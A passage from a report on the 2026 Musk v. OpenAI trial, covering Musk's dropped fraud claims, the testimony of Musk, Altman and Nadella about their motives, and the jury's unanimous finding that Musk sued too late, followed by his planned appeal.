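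Three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop both fraud claims. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, say that he wanted to "streamline" the case. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives another likely reason. Musk was now asking for any money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the judge had ruled that because he sought no compensation for himself, he couldn't win punitive damages either. Fraud would therefore have been hard to prove and would have added little to what he could win.

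The judge had already found enough evidence of possible fraud to justify a trial, though she had not found that anyone committed it. Musk therefore dropped the fraud claims even though she had allowed them to go forward. They were the claims that depended most directly on whether Altman had set out to deceive him.

Musk's change to the remedy he sought is evidence about his motives. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) quotes his promise to seek nothing for "himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls", which answered the judge's concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself. He was asking for as much as $134 billion, so even a small chance of winning it was worth a great deal. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, and either order would have helped xAI even without a payment. OpenAI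 called his late change an "ambush" and part of a publicity campaign.

OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted control in 2017, left when he couldn't get it, and sued because the company flourished without him. It had also countersued over an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, which it called a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. The judge allowed the countersuit to go ahead without ruling that the offer was a sham.

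### What each man said about his motives

Musk was the first witness. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports that Musk said he started out enthusiastic about Altman and the other founders, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 concluded that they were betraying their promise. He admitted that he had first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said that new shareholders would have diluted his control, as they had at Tesla, where he now owns about 15 per cent.

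Altman testified two weeks later that Musk had said he wanted control only at first but wouldn't sign a contract committing him to give it up. In CSET's terms, such a contract would have tied Musk's hands, and he would have lost little by signing it if he meant to give up control. His refusal would therefore be fairly strong evidence that he wanted the option of keeping it. However, the court heard about the refusal from Musk's opponent, and Musk had put a plan for a larger board in writing in September 2017.

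Savitt mostly did not challenge Musk's fear of AI and argued instead that Musk was at least as interested in profit as OpenAI's team. When he asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety work, Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. Savitt then mentioned a "safety card", an informal name for a developer's document describing a model's risks and test results. Musk smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?" Axios notes that xAI publishes the same kind of document and calls it a model card. Someone who had followed OpenAI's safety record closely would probably have recognised the term, but Musk's complaint was about who owned the company and didn't depend on knowing its safety documents.

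Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments in OpenAI broke any commitment. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that Musk formed his objection late.

Altman attributed Musk's conduct to jealousy. He told the jury that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it began, about a tenth of Musk's eventual contribution, and then "a multiple of that" in his own shares, which went to early staff. Bloomberg reports that he has no direct stake in OpenAI but confirmed an indirect one through Y Combinator. Altman's gifts, like Musk's donations, helped build a laboratory in which the donor had a leading role.

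Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." Molo then cited people who disagreed. Former board members had testified that they removed Altman in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Murati said in video testimony that he did not always tell the truth, and Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman has a financial interest in, including the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

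This testimony makes Altman's unsupported word worth less, but like Amodei's notes, it mostly concerns events years after the essays.

The judge kept the danger of AI out of the trial. When Molo asked what his expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could discuss, she answered that existential risk was outside the trial's scope. She also cut Musk short when he talked about doomsday. This was sensible in a dispute about a charity, and jurors can decide whether someone feels a fear without knowing whether it is reasonable. But it left both sides less room to question the founders about exactly what they had feared in 2015, which would have been more useful for this report than more testimony about share percentages.

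In closing arguments, both sides asked the jury to choose between Musk and Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Molo telling jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". Eddy exaggerated, since the emails support parts of his story, including his early alarm about DeepMind.

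### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had brought claims against OpenAI and its founders for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a related claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed all three claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

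Nobody therefore ruled on whether Altman had deceived Musk. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk had testified that he waited because he believed Altman's reassurances, and IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* quotes him comparing his early doubts to thinking that someone might steal your car. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue more than three years before he did. That weakens his claim that he recognised the betrayal only in late 2022, but it doesn't show whether Altman deceived him in 2015, because a real victim can also be slow to sue.

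Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Savitt said outside the court that the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), but the jurors had made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had unquestionably enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it, but the jury had not found that they did. Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

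Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December 2026. His chances look poor because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, such as the date by which he knew enough to sue. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said that appeals on this kind of question are very rare because the rule is usually clear. If Musk won a new trial, it would probably be about the charitable trust and the money, since he dropped the fraud claims.
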